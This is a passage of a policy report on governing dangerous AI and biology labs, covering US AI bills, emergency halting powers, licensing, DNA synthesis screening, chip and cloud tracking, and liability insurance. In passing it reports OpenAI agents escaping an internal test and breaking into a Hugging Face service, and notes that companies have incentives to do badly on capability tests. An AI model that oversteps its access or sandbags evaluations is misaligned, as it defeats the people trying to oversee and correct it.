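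Congress therefore cannot assume that inspectors could enter an AI company at will. Courts might accept that work with deadly pathogens justifies unannounced visits, but AI is a new industry with hardly any history of regulation. A law could make inspections a condition of a licence, as the Select Agent Program does, although courts sometimes object when the government makes people give up a right in exchange for a benefit. A legally safer law would also let inspectors get a warrant quickly and rely on the usual emergency exception to the warrant requirement.

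Surprise inspections are less useful at an AI company than at a biology lab. An inspector can see a broken safety cabinet in one visit, but would need days with a company's records to understand what its AI agents have been doing. A law that required companies to keep those records, and let them challenge a demand for access in court, would probably be easier to defend than one that relied on surprise inspections.

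### Voluntary tests and informal approval

The US has no licensing law for AI, but companies cannot always release a model when they like. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary system in which developers may give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licences or permits. In August the administration settled on a framework for testing the models but did not publish it.

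Even before the order, Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that companies should not help design their own supervision and that a review with no consequences is not meaningful oversight. In June, however, the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reported that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, called it awkward that the Commerce Department had to rely on an export law to hold the models back.

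People disagree about what to call this arrangement. Press reports have described officials deciding who gets access to new models, while the White House says it does not approve releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's approach as, in effect, approval before release. Both accounts could be fair, because no law requires a company to wait for approval, but a company that has watched a rival lose three weeks of business may decide to wait.

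This informal system can stop a model quickly, which the state laws cannot do. But a company cannot look up the standard it has to meet, and the public cannot tell whether officials hold different companies to the same standard.

### Three bills in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, three bills in Congress would give the government formal power to block dangerous AI models, but none is law. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stricter state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft and is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill, but Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version.

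| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the main check happens | Before release | Before use inside the company and before release | Through audits and outside assessments, with no approval required for each model |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| Standard | A model needs approval | The government sets standards that models must meet | No binding federal safety standards |
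| Who can block a model | The new Commerce Department regulator | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Department |
| Automated AI research | No direct limit on its pace | Possible limits on its pace and a minimum level of human oversight | Disclosure and audits |

The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest. Hashim and colleagues explain that officials could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it uses to develop them. Officials could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research. It is the only one of the bills that deals directly with the race between companies, because officials could impose similar limits on all of them.

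The draft's biggest weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after the bill became law, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. Dario Amodei's warning about swarms of agents, made in September 2026, covered only the next 6 to 12 months.

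The July version of the FRONTIER Act also included an emergency power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The nonprofit Fathom (2026) supports the bill, but wants the government to be able to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

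That criticism seems to fit the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents took over an internal service on 5 July, but few people would have called that an imminent catastrophe. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would have come too late, because the agents escaped during an internal test. Government evaluators working at OpenAI would have had the best chance of stopping the test, but only if the staff who saw each warning had told them.

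### Who should give the order?

Other proposals would give different bodies the power to stop a model. The American AI Security Act, by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency with expertise in hacking. MeriTalk reports that the agency would have 30 days to examine a model and could take another 30. The company would then generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed the deadline, the company could proceed with the release.

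Automatic approval after a missed deadline protects companies from an agency that never decides, but an understaffed agency would let some models through unexamined. If a missed deadline meant refusal instead, officials could block a model by doing nothing. Letting a model through unexamined is the worse error when the model might cause a catastrophe. Automatic approval makes much more sense for a minor update to a familiar model.

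Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a gap in the bill, which covers only systems that a company offers to others and only incidents outside structured tests. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test with a model that OpenAI had not released.

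Anthropic has quietly offered Congress its own draft bill. According to CNA, the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge to halt a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent, and serious enough to kill or badly injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. No other part of the government could suspend the model's development or use. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

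The Pentagon banned Anthropic in February, and after what happened to the company in June, it has an obvious interest in involving a judge. But the reason for involving one applies to every company. Officials who can halt a company's model on their own word could use that power to punish critics or reward friends. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so speed is less of a problem than evidence. A judge would need convincing evidence of imminent disaster, which may not exist until it is too late.

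A law could let officials order a halt of a few days on reasonable suspicion, then require them to justify a longer one to a judge who can see the confidential evidence. This would prevent a dangerous training run from continuing during months of litigation, though a mistaken order would delay the company's work by a few days.

### The EU and the Federal Trade Commission

The European Union does not license AI models before release, but it has had stronger powers to intervene since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself or through independent experts. It can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's sale, or have the model withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

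Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 operations in training, or of learning that it will, so officials may hear about a model before it is finished. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them. Withdrawing a model from the market would do little if the company uses it only internally, and lawyers still disagree about how far the act covers such use.

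In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating AI companies under its long-standing power to police deceptive and unfair business practices. A company that publishes a safety promise and then ignores it could therefore face FTC action. The FTC can demand internal documents and ask a court to stop an illegal practice. But it has no safety standard for AI models, so a company that promised little and was open about it with customers would be harder to pursue.

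### The case for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) made an influential early case for government supervision of frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, gave three reasons why ordinary regulation might not be enough: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is available, and models can spread quickly to many people. They proposed safety standards and a duty to register and report, and suggested that governments might also need to license the release or even the development of the most capable models.

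OpenAI itself supported licensing in 2023. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the political mood then changed, as the federal government grew more worried about overregulation and opposed state laws. The incidents of 2026 have brought the idea back. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and other groups in a letter to Senate leaders. They asked for binding government standards, and for independent tests before companies use models internally or release them.

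The economic argument for licensing is fairly strong. Neither a fine afterwards nor a public report beforehand would necessarily stop the biotech company in the earlier example from running its experiment, because the company could never lose more than it was worth. A regulator who could refuse permission could stop the experiment without persuading the company that it was a bad idea. Licensing also helps with the unilateralist's curse, since the most optimistic lab in the country would no longer decide alone. But the regulator's mistakes would affect every lab, and it would sometimes forbid useful work.

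### What would count as self-improvement?

Objections to licensing often start with what would trigger it. Several proposals focus on "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. AI already helps to build its successors, so a law has to say how much help is too much. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, shows how hard it is to define a trigger. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research and to get into secure systems without authorisation. Current models already speed up some research, and OpenAI's agents broke into a secure system in July. The bill's effect would therefore depend heavily on how many of the criteria a model had to meet.

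The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned in June that nobody yet had the necessary measures of self-improvement or loss of control, or enough certified assessors. It also warned that if Congress cancelled state laws before putting the new federal tests in place, companies might face neither for years. The three December bills largely avoid that danger by leaving stricter state laws in force, but they don't make it any easier to develop ways to measure self-improvement or loss of control.

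Under the SAFE AI Act draft, officials could limit the inputs to AI development, which partly avoids the problem of measuring self-improvement. Computation, for example, is much easier to measure. But if a company's computation were held at this year's level and better methods made each unit twice as productive, its effective resources would still double, so officials would have to tighten the limit over time. A limit on capabilities would avoid this but require a reliable test, and companies have a strong incentive to do badly on a test that could slow them down.

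A less ambitious bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the Commerce Department's testing centre to track how well AI systems develop new models on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. It responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Monitoring would not stop a lab from proceeding, but a regulator will need several years of such measurements before it can set a sensible limit.

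### Newcomers, experts and delay

Licensing can also protect large companies from competition. The opinion piece *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by Amuse on X, describes a hypothetical system with so few qualified assessors that new companies run out of money while waiting to be assessed. The shortage would work much like a ban. Leading companies have tried to influence the rules, as Anthropic's private draft shows.

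The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly met this objection. It covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), but put heavier duties on larger companies. Amuse on X explains that only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI development spending would need continuing assessment by a licensed organisation. The government would also study the market for assessors each year. The revenue and spending thresholds would spare most start-ups, but they would also spare a rich newcomer with no revenue, even if its models were as dangerous as any other company's.

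Whoever does the testing will face a shortage of experts. Hatheway notes that most of the researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that make them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Gottheimer prefers government testing because he thinks outside organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances. But the government's testing centre is small, and Congress cannot increase the supply of experienced evaluators by setting a deadline. Licence fees from the largest developers could pay for better salaries, though hiring would still take time.

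Congress is slow too. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in September that none of the bills had reached the House floor, and quoted Obernolte calling the process "frustratingly slow". Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by President Trump, who prefers the industry to police itself. Public opinion might help them, since 64% of Americans in a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC thought AI was developing too fast.

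### Regulating the company as a whole

Most of these proposals call for checks on one model at a time. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that lawmakers should focus on the company instead. A rule could apply once a company spent enough on AI research, regardless of the properties of its newest model. The regulator would then examine how the company protects its secrets, supervises its agents and decides how to respond to warnings, much as a bank regulator examines the whole bank rather than each loan.

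This approach suits AI because developers change their models constantly and many of the dangers come from how a company uses a model. Approval of one version may mean little a month later, as OpenAI's trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests. An inspector looking at the whole company could have asked why OpenAI's riskiest tests in July had the weakest protection.

Company-level rules can also miss dangerous work and burden harmless work. A small developer might build a dangerous biology model cheaply enough to stay below any spending threshold, while a large company would face costs on harmless work. A spending threshold makes even less sense for laboratory biology, because an experiment with a dangerous virus may need only a few people and an ordinary budget. Canada instead decides whether a licence is needed based on the pathogen, and licenses the organisation that handles it.

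The horsepox case suggests that labs need separate checks on their most dangerous steps as well as a general licence. The Select Agent Program already requires both, since a registered lab needs further permission before it makes certain pathogens resistant to drugs. An AI law could likewise license the company and require further permission for a short list of activities, such as letting AI agents train a more capable successor with little human supervision. The company could then make routine updates without waiting for approval, while inspectors who already knew it examined the listed activities.

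## Can governments control a lab's supplies instead of the lab?

A licensing office can supervise only the labs it knows about, and no biosafety regulator knew about the one in Reedley. But every lab has to buy supplies, and a few of these are chokepoints, meaning that only a small number of companies sell them. If a government requires those sellers to check their customers, it has far fewer businesses to watch, and the checks happen before the dangerous work begins.

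American pharmacies have similarly restricted sales of cold medicine since 2006, because illegal labs were turning a common ingredient into methamphetamine. Buyers must show identification and can buy only a limited amount. At first, fewer people made the drug at home. Then producers in Mexico took over much of the market, and they later switched to a method that did not need the medicine.

A good chokepoint therefore must have few suppliers, at home or abroad, and no easy substitute. Sellers must also be able to tell dangerous orders from harmless ones. Otherwise they have to restrict every buyer, as pharmacies do even with people who just have a cold. Synthetic DNA and AI chips each meet some of these conditions.

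### How a company screens a DNA order

Biologists no longer need a sample of an organism to get its genes. They can send a sequence of DNA letters, called nucleotides, to a company that makes the molecule and posts it back. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls these companies one of the few chokepoints between knowing how to make a pathogen and being able to do it. A company that screens its orders goes through roughly these steps:

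1. It checks the customer. Staff confirm who is ordering, whether the person works for a real institution, and whether the order makes sense for that institution.
2. Software compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Under the US framework of 2024, a sequence raised concern if its closest match was to a pathogen or toxin on a government control list, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. There was an exception for sequences that also occur in unregulated organisms, because dangerous and harmless species share many genes.
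3. A specialist reviews any match, works out what the sequence does, and may ask the customer what it is for.
4. The company fills, delays or refuses the order. It keeps a record, and may report a suspicious customer to the authorities.

Human review is the expensive step. Suppose a company gets a million orders a year, ten of them dangerous, and its software flags all ten and 1% of the rest. Staff would have to review about 10,000 orders, 99.9% of them harmless. At half an hour each, that is 5,000 hours of work a year, or about three full-time specialists.

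Customer checks can keep dangerous DNA from people with no good reason to want it, but they were never meant to assess whether a legitimate lab has underestimated a risk. The Alberta team bought the DNA for its horsepox virus from a commercial supplier, and any company checking that order would have found a respected virologist with a plausible medical purpose.

### What the law requires

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three ways to get more companies to screen: voluntary guidance, which Britain has used; conditions on public money, which the United States uses; and a law that binds everyone, which the European Commission has proposed.

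The 2024 British guidance addresses both the companies that supply synthetic DNA and the people who use it. But a minister, Lord Vallance, confirmed in February 2026 that it was voluntary, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026).

The European Commission published its proposal for a Biotech Act on 16 December 2025 (Baker McKenzie, *EU Biotech Act Unveiled*, 2025). The proposal mostly aims to help European biotech firms compete. It would also impose screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that make DNA in the customer's own lab (White & Case, *EU Biotech Act*). One reason it gives for common rules is that national rules differ and some countries have none (proposal text, published by the Council of the EU). The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it binds any supplier.

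American policy on DNA synthesis screening has changed direction several times. Screening began as voluntary best practice in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that followed it (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). In May 2025 President Trump told agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement arrived 15 months after his deadline, and in the meantime companies struggled to tell what the government expected. On 2 October, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that a stricter standard was due in 11 days and that the promised guidance on how to meet it had not appeared.

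The White House finally issued its new policy on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, describes it in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life sciences money will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, has verified
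- verify their customers
- report orders that still worry them after review
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also test suppliers and screening software by sending them realistic trial orders. Under the 2024 framework, the government mostly relied on companies to declare that they complied. The penalties resemble those in the July policy on gain-of-function research. The screening policy takes full effect in October 2027.

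### Who can still buy without a check?

The new US policy does not cover companies, private labs or individuals that take no federal research money. Many of them will have their orders screened anyway, because a supplier with both public and private customers may find it simpler to check everyone. But a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

Two bills in Congress would close much of this gap. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version in February. It would require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), from Cotton's office. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill early in 2027. Major American suppliers support a law for the whole market because their careful procedures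 now put them at a disadvantage against competitors that skip them. In June, the heads of the leading AI companies signed an open letter on AI and bioweapons that also asked Congress for mandatory screening.

Benchtop synthesisers are a harder problem, because a lab that owns one does not have to send orders to anybody. The new policy requires the machine to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST sets. This is a good design, but again only federally funded buyers have to choose such a machine. A rule about purchases also does little about machines that labs already own. Monrad and colleagues (2026), who run programmes at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that as far as they know, nobody works full time on securing these devices.

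### How well does screening work?

Screening software is best at recognising sequences that resemble known threats. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) cites a warning from NIST that AI could design dangerous sequences that current tools would miss. Suppliers are therefore trying to move from checking whether a sequence resembles a listed pathogen to predicting what it would do, which is much harder. Monrad and colleagues think advances in laboratory technique and AI agents have already made many existing screening methods inadequate unless they are improved. They are optimistic about the improvements, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being robust.

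An AI-designed sequence may also not work, so someone has to make and test it. A designer who needs many attempts has to place many orders, and each order gives a supplier another chance to notice.

For 2030, Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, 90% of those succeed, and someone picks a supplier at random. The chance that the supplier catches the order is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If that person tries three suppliers, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.72^3) that at least one fills the order, but a 98% chance (1 − 0.28^3) that at least one catches it.

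Reporting therefore matters at least as much as refusal. Turning away a suspicious customer without telling anyone mostly sends the customer to another supplier, while a report could alert the police and other suppliers. Monrad and colleagues are working on ways to pass such warnings to law enforcement. They also want to keep outsiders from knowing which suppliers are likely to let an order through, but this may conflict with the government's need to tell grant holders which suppliers it has certified.

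### What chips reveal about an AI developer

Developers use the same chips to train dangerous and harmless AI models, so the type of chip they buy is not a warning sign in the way a suspicious DNA sequence is. But frontier developers need so many chips that a government can use the quantity bought to identify who may be training a frontier model.

Nvidia sells most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of these chips for Nvidia, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. Large developers such as Google also design their own chips, but they rely on much the same manufacturers.

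A regulator can estimate the computation in a training run from either the model or the hardware. For the model, developers multiply the number of weights it uses for each token (a word or part of a word) by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. A model that uses a trillion weights per token and trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state laws on AI. For the hardware, Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. Each chip therefore does about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a run of 10^26 operations in that time needs about 32,000 chips.

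At roughly $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $1 billion. With their cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 45 megawatts, enough for at least 35,000 American homes. A company using newer chips would need fewer of them, but it still couldn't easily hide such a building from its electricity supplier. If the company reports a much lower figure for the training run than the regulator would expect from the hardware, the regulator has a reason to ask what else the chips were used for.

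President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used both approaches. Developers had to tell the government when they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. With such reports, officials would know which companies to examine before training had finished, but not whether a model was dangerous.

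### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, or falling almost threefold a year. Some estimates of the rate are higher. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the computation needed falls to a tenth in ln 10 / ln g years, which is 2.1 years when g is 3 and 1.3 years when g is 6.

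The table shows what happens to an ability that takes 10^26 operations today, assuming for simplicity that the developer always uses H100s for 90 days.

| Years from now | Operations needed, 3× a year | Chips | Operations needed, 6× a year | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 11,000 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |
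| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 130 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 |

A start-up that can afford 150 chips would get the ability in about three years at the faster rate and five at the slower one. Faster chips would shorten the wait. The wait would also be shorter if a leading company published its model's weights or someone stole them, because running a trained model takes far less computation than training one.

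Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but it would soon cover universities and small firms that pose little danger. They could also leave it at 10^26 operations. The leading companies use their efficiency gains to build more capable models, so they will stay above the threshold, and new dangers will probably appear in their models first. On that view, the threshold is useful for finding the frontier developers, though not for finding every dangerous model, and the years before everyone else catches up can be used to prepare defences.

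Biden's order set a threshold of only 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. On the same assumptions, training a model at that threshold takes 32 chips, a purchase too small for any government to spot.

### Where do the chips go after the sale?

Chip makers know who first buys each chip, but that buyer can resell it or rent it out. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, which gives some buyers a strong reason to hide where the chips end up.

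The best-known allegations concern Megaspeed, a Singapore company that split from a Chinese gaming business in 2023 and became a large Nvidia customer. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's technology and that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether it was helping Chinese companies evade the export rules. Singapore's police were also investigating. Nvidia said it had found no reason to think that anyone had diverted the chips. These are allegations, and the same facts could have an innocent explanation. The export rules were written mainly for physical shipments, but a Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet gets much the same benefit as one that smuggles them into China.

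Chip smuggling does happen. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. That much money would buy roughly 5,000 H100s, which is enough to matter to a developer with efficient methods but well short of the 32,000 in the example above.

The Megaspeed case suggests that checking the first buyer is not enough, especially when the buyer is new and its orders are huge. Inspectors could count chips in data centres, or the chips could help report their own location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it and cannot be in mainland China. This would reveal where a chip is, but not who is using it over the internet.

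### Checking cloud customers

Many developers rent chips from a cloud provider, which can see who is using them more easily than a chip maker can. The provider knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long, so it can work out how much computing the customer can do without looking at the customer's code or data. For example, a customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can do about 10^24 operations, far below the threshold.

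Banks already have to establish who their customers are and report suspicious payments. A similar rule would require cloud providers to confirm who is renting very large amounts of computing, find out who really controls those customers, and report training runs above a threshold to the government. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a version that covered only foreign customers, but the Biden administration left office a year later without putting it into force. An American start-up could worry a regulator as much as a foreign one, so a rule meant to find unknown developers should cover domestic customers too.

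A customer could split its computing work between several providers so that none saw the full amount. Providers would therefore have to report to one office that could add up the amounts, much as DNA suppliers need somewhere to send their warnings. The office would still learn little about Google, because Google trains its models in its own data centres and would be reporting on itself.

### Privacy, cost and customers who go elsewhere

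A DNA order can reveal what a biotech firm is working on years before it has a product. Under the November policy, suppliers will hold these records for at least eight years, and screening services will send flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. Since most flagged orders are harmless, some scientists will probably attract the FBI's attention for ordinary vaccine research. Cloud customers have another worry, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent computing to AI developers while building models that compete with theirs. A law could reduce both problems by limiting what sellers collect, how long they keep it and who may see it, and a cloud provider could report the size of a training run without disclosing its contents.

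Screening also costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less or deliver faster. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers could be persuaded to screen without a treaty if they want access to the American market. That incentive should work on companies that want American customers, but not on a supplier that sells only at home, and ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China. Cloud customers could also move to a country without checks, though moving work that runs on tens of thousands of chips is slower and more conspicuous than ordering from another DNA company.

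These objections are good reasons to keep the checks narrow. They apply more strongly to a compute threshold low enough to cover thousands of ordinary businesses than to DNA screening, which would mean only a form and perhaps a short delay for most customers.

### Small strangers and large, well-known labs

DNA screening is most useful against a small, unknown actor. Someone without an established laboratory has to buy a lot from outside and has no reputation to help get an unusual order approved, while a large drug company has both a reputation and its own equipment. Chip controls are more useful against large companies, because the few that train frontier models have to buy chips on a scale that governments can see. A small group using a downloaded model on rented chips looks like any other customer. The two controls help each other when a small group uses AI to design a pathogen, since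 the group still has to get the DNA from somewhere.

Neither control stops a lab that already has what it needs. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks worked where the spores were kept, and the vials in Reedley were already in the refrigerators. OpenAI had its models and computing long before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so checking purchases that month would not have prevented the break-in. A lab can also grow more of a virus it already has, and anyone with a file of model weights can copy it.

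Unlike a lab that buys DNA, a lab that rents computing power needs its supplier's cooperation every day. A cloud provider could switch off a customer's chips within minutes if a court or regulator told it to. It is less likely to do so on its own initiative. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have invested billions in Anthropic, so the companies best able to cut off a frontier developer would lose a lot of money by doing it.

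## Can liability and insurance make a lab careful before harm occurs?

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can make carelessness more expensive for a lab than caution. Courts award damages only after an accident, but a company that expects to pay them has a reason to prevent the accident.

Suppose a laboratory has a 10% chance of an accident that would cost its neighbours $100 million, and a $1 million ventilation system would cut the chance to 5%. If the lab is liable for the harm, the system saves it $5 million in expected damages, so it buys the system even if no official knows about it. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) calls such a precaution cost-justified because it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

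### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm it causes only if the victim shows that it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. American courts already apply strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

Victims of an AI company would find negligence hard to prove. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, calls proving it an impossible burden, because a few companies hold the evidence about a model's design, training and safety. It also complains that developers use contracts to shift responsibility onto smaller firms, which can do little to test or fix the model. Its model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

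The choice of liability rule also affects which projects a lab takes on. Under negligence, a lab that takes every reasonable precaution with an altered influenza virus owes nothing if the virus escapes anyway, so it has no financial reason to ask whether the experiment is worth doing. Strict liability makes the remaining risk a cost of the experiment. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI makes the same argument for AI.

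Strict liability can also discourage useful work, because a company may have to pay for all the harm from a product while earning only part of its benefit. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine led several American manufacturers to stop making it, although the vaccine did far more good than harm. In 1986, Congress created a no-fault compensation fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, to keep the remaining manufacturers in business.

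### When the damages are more than the company owns

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed what happens when a company is judgment-proof, the legal term for being unable to pay in full for the harm it causes.

Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. A $1 billion precaution would halve that chance, reducing expected harm by $5 billion, so it is clearly worth buying for society. But the company can lose only its $50 billion, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by just 0.05% of that, or $25 million, and the company declines to buy it.

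The table shows how much the same company would save under different arrangements.

| Who pays for the harm | What the company saves by buying the $1 billion precaution |
|---|---|
| The company, under strict liability | $25 million |
| The company, but only if it had not bought the precaution (negligence) | $50 million |
| The company, plus an insurer with $100 billion of cover, under strict liability | $75 million, if the insurer cuts the premium to match the risk |
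| Someone able to pay the full $10 trillion | $5 billion |

Negligence does better than strict liability in this example because taking the precaution frees the company from all damages, even if the disaster still happens. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that either rule can do better, depending partly on whether care requires money or only effort. Here neither rule comes close to making the precaution worthwhile for the company. Under strict liability, the company would need $2 trillion in assets before the precaution saved it $1 billion in expected damages.

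Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, was worth more than $2 trillion in early 2026. But much of an AI company's market value depends on expected future profits, and a catastrophe would wipe out that value just as victims tried to collect. A large company can also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. In a 1966 New York case, a taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this arrangement alone did not make him personally liable for a badly injured pedestrian's damages.

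### Making the company buy insurance

Governments could require a company to have enough money to pay for an accident before it works on dangerous projects. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005), Shavell finds that such a rule makes companies more careful but also shuts out some that cannot meet it. A small vaccine lab might have to close even if its work was worth the risk.

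Compulsory insurance lets a small lab keep operating if it can afford the premium. Shavell concludes that insurance tends to improve safety when the insurer can see how careful its customer is, and to weaken it when the insurer cannot. If an insurer charges the same premium whether or not a lab maintains its air filters, the lab saves nothing by replacing them. American boiler insurers solved this problem in the nineteenth century by sending engineers to inspect the boilers. They could also learn from many past explosions, whereas insurers covering pandemics and runaway AI lack a comparable history of accidents.

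There is also too little insurance to buy. The world's reinsurers, which insure insurers, together have less than $1 trillion in capital, and they also need it for hurricanes and earthquakes. Even with $100 billion of cover, the company in the table would save only $75 million.

An insurer could still provide a second opinion on the danger. A lab that believes its experiment is safe will ignore the threat of damages, but it would have to pay a high premium if the insurer judged the experiment dangerous. Competition between insurers weakens this check, because the lab will choose the cheapest quote, which may come from whichever insurer most underestimates the risk. This is the winner's curse again, though experienced insurers know about it and have reason to allow for it because their own money is at stake.

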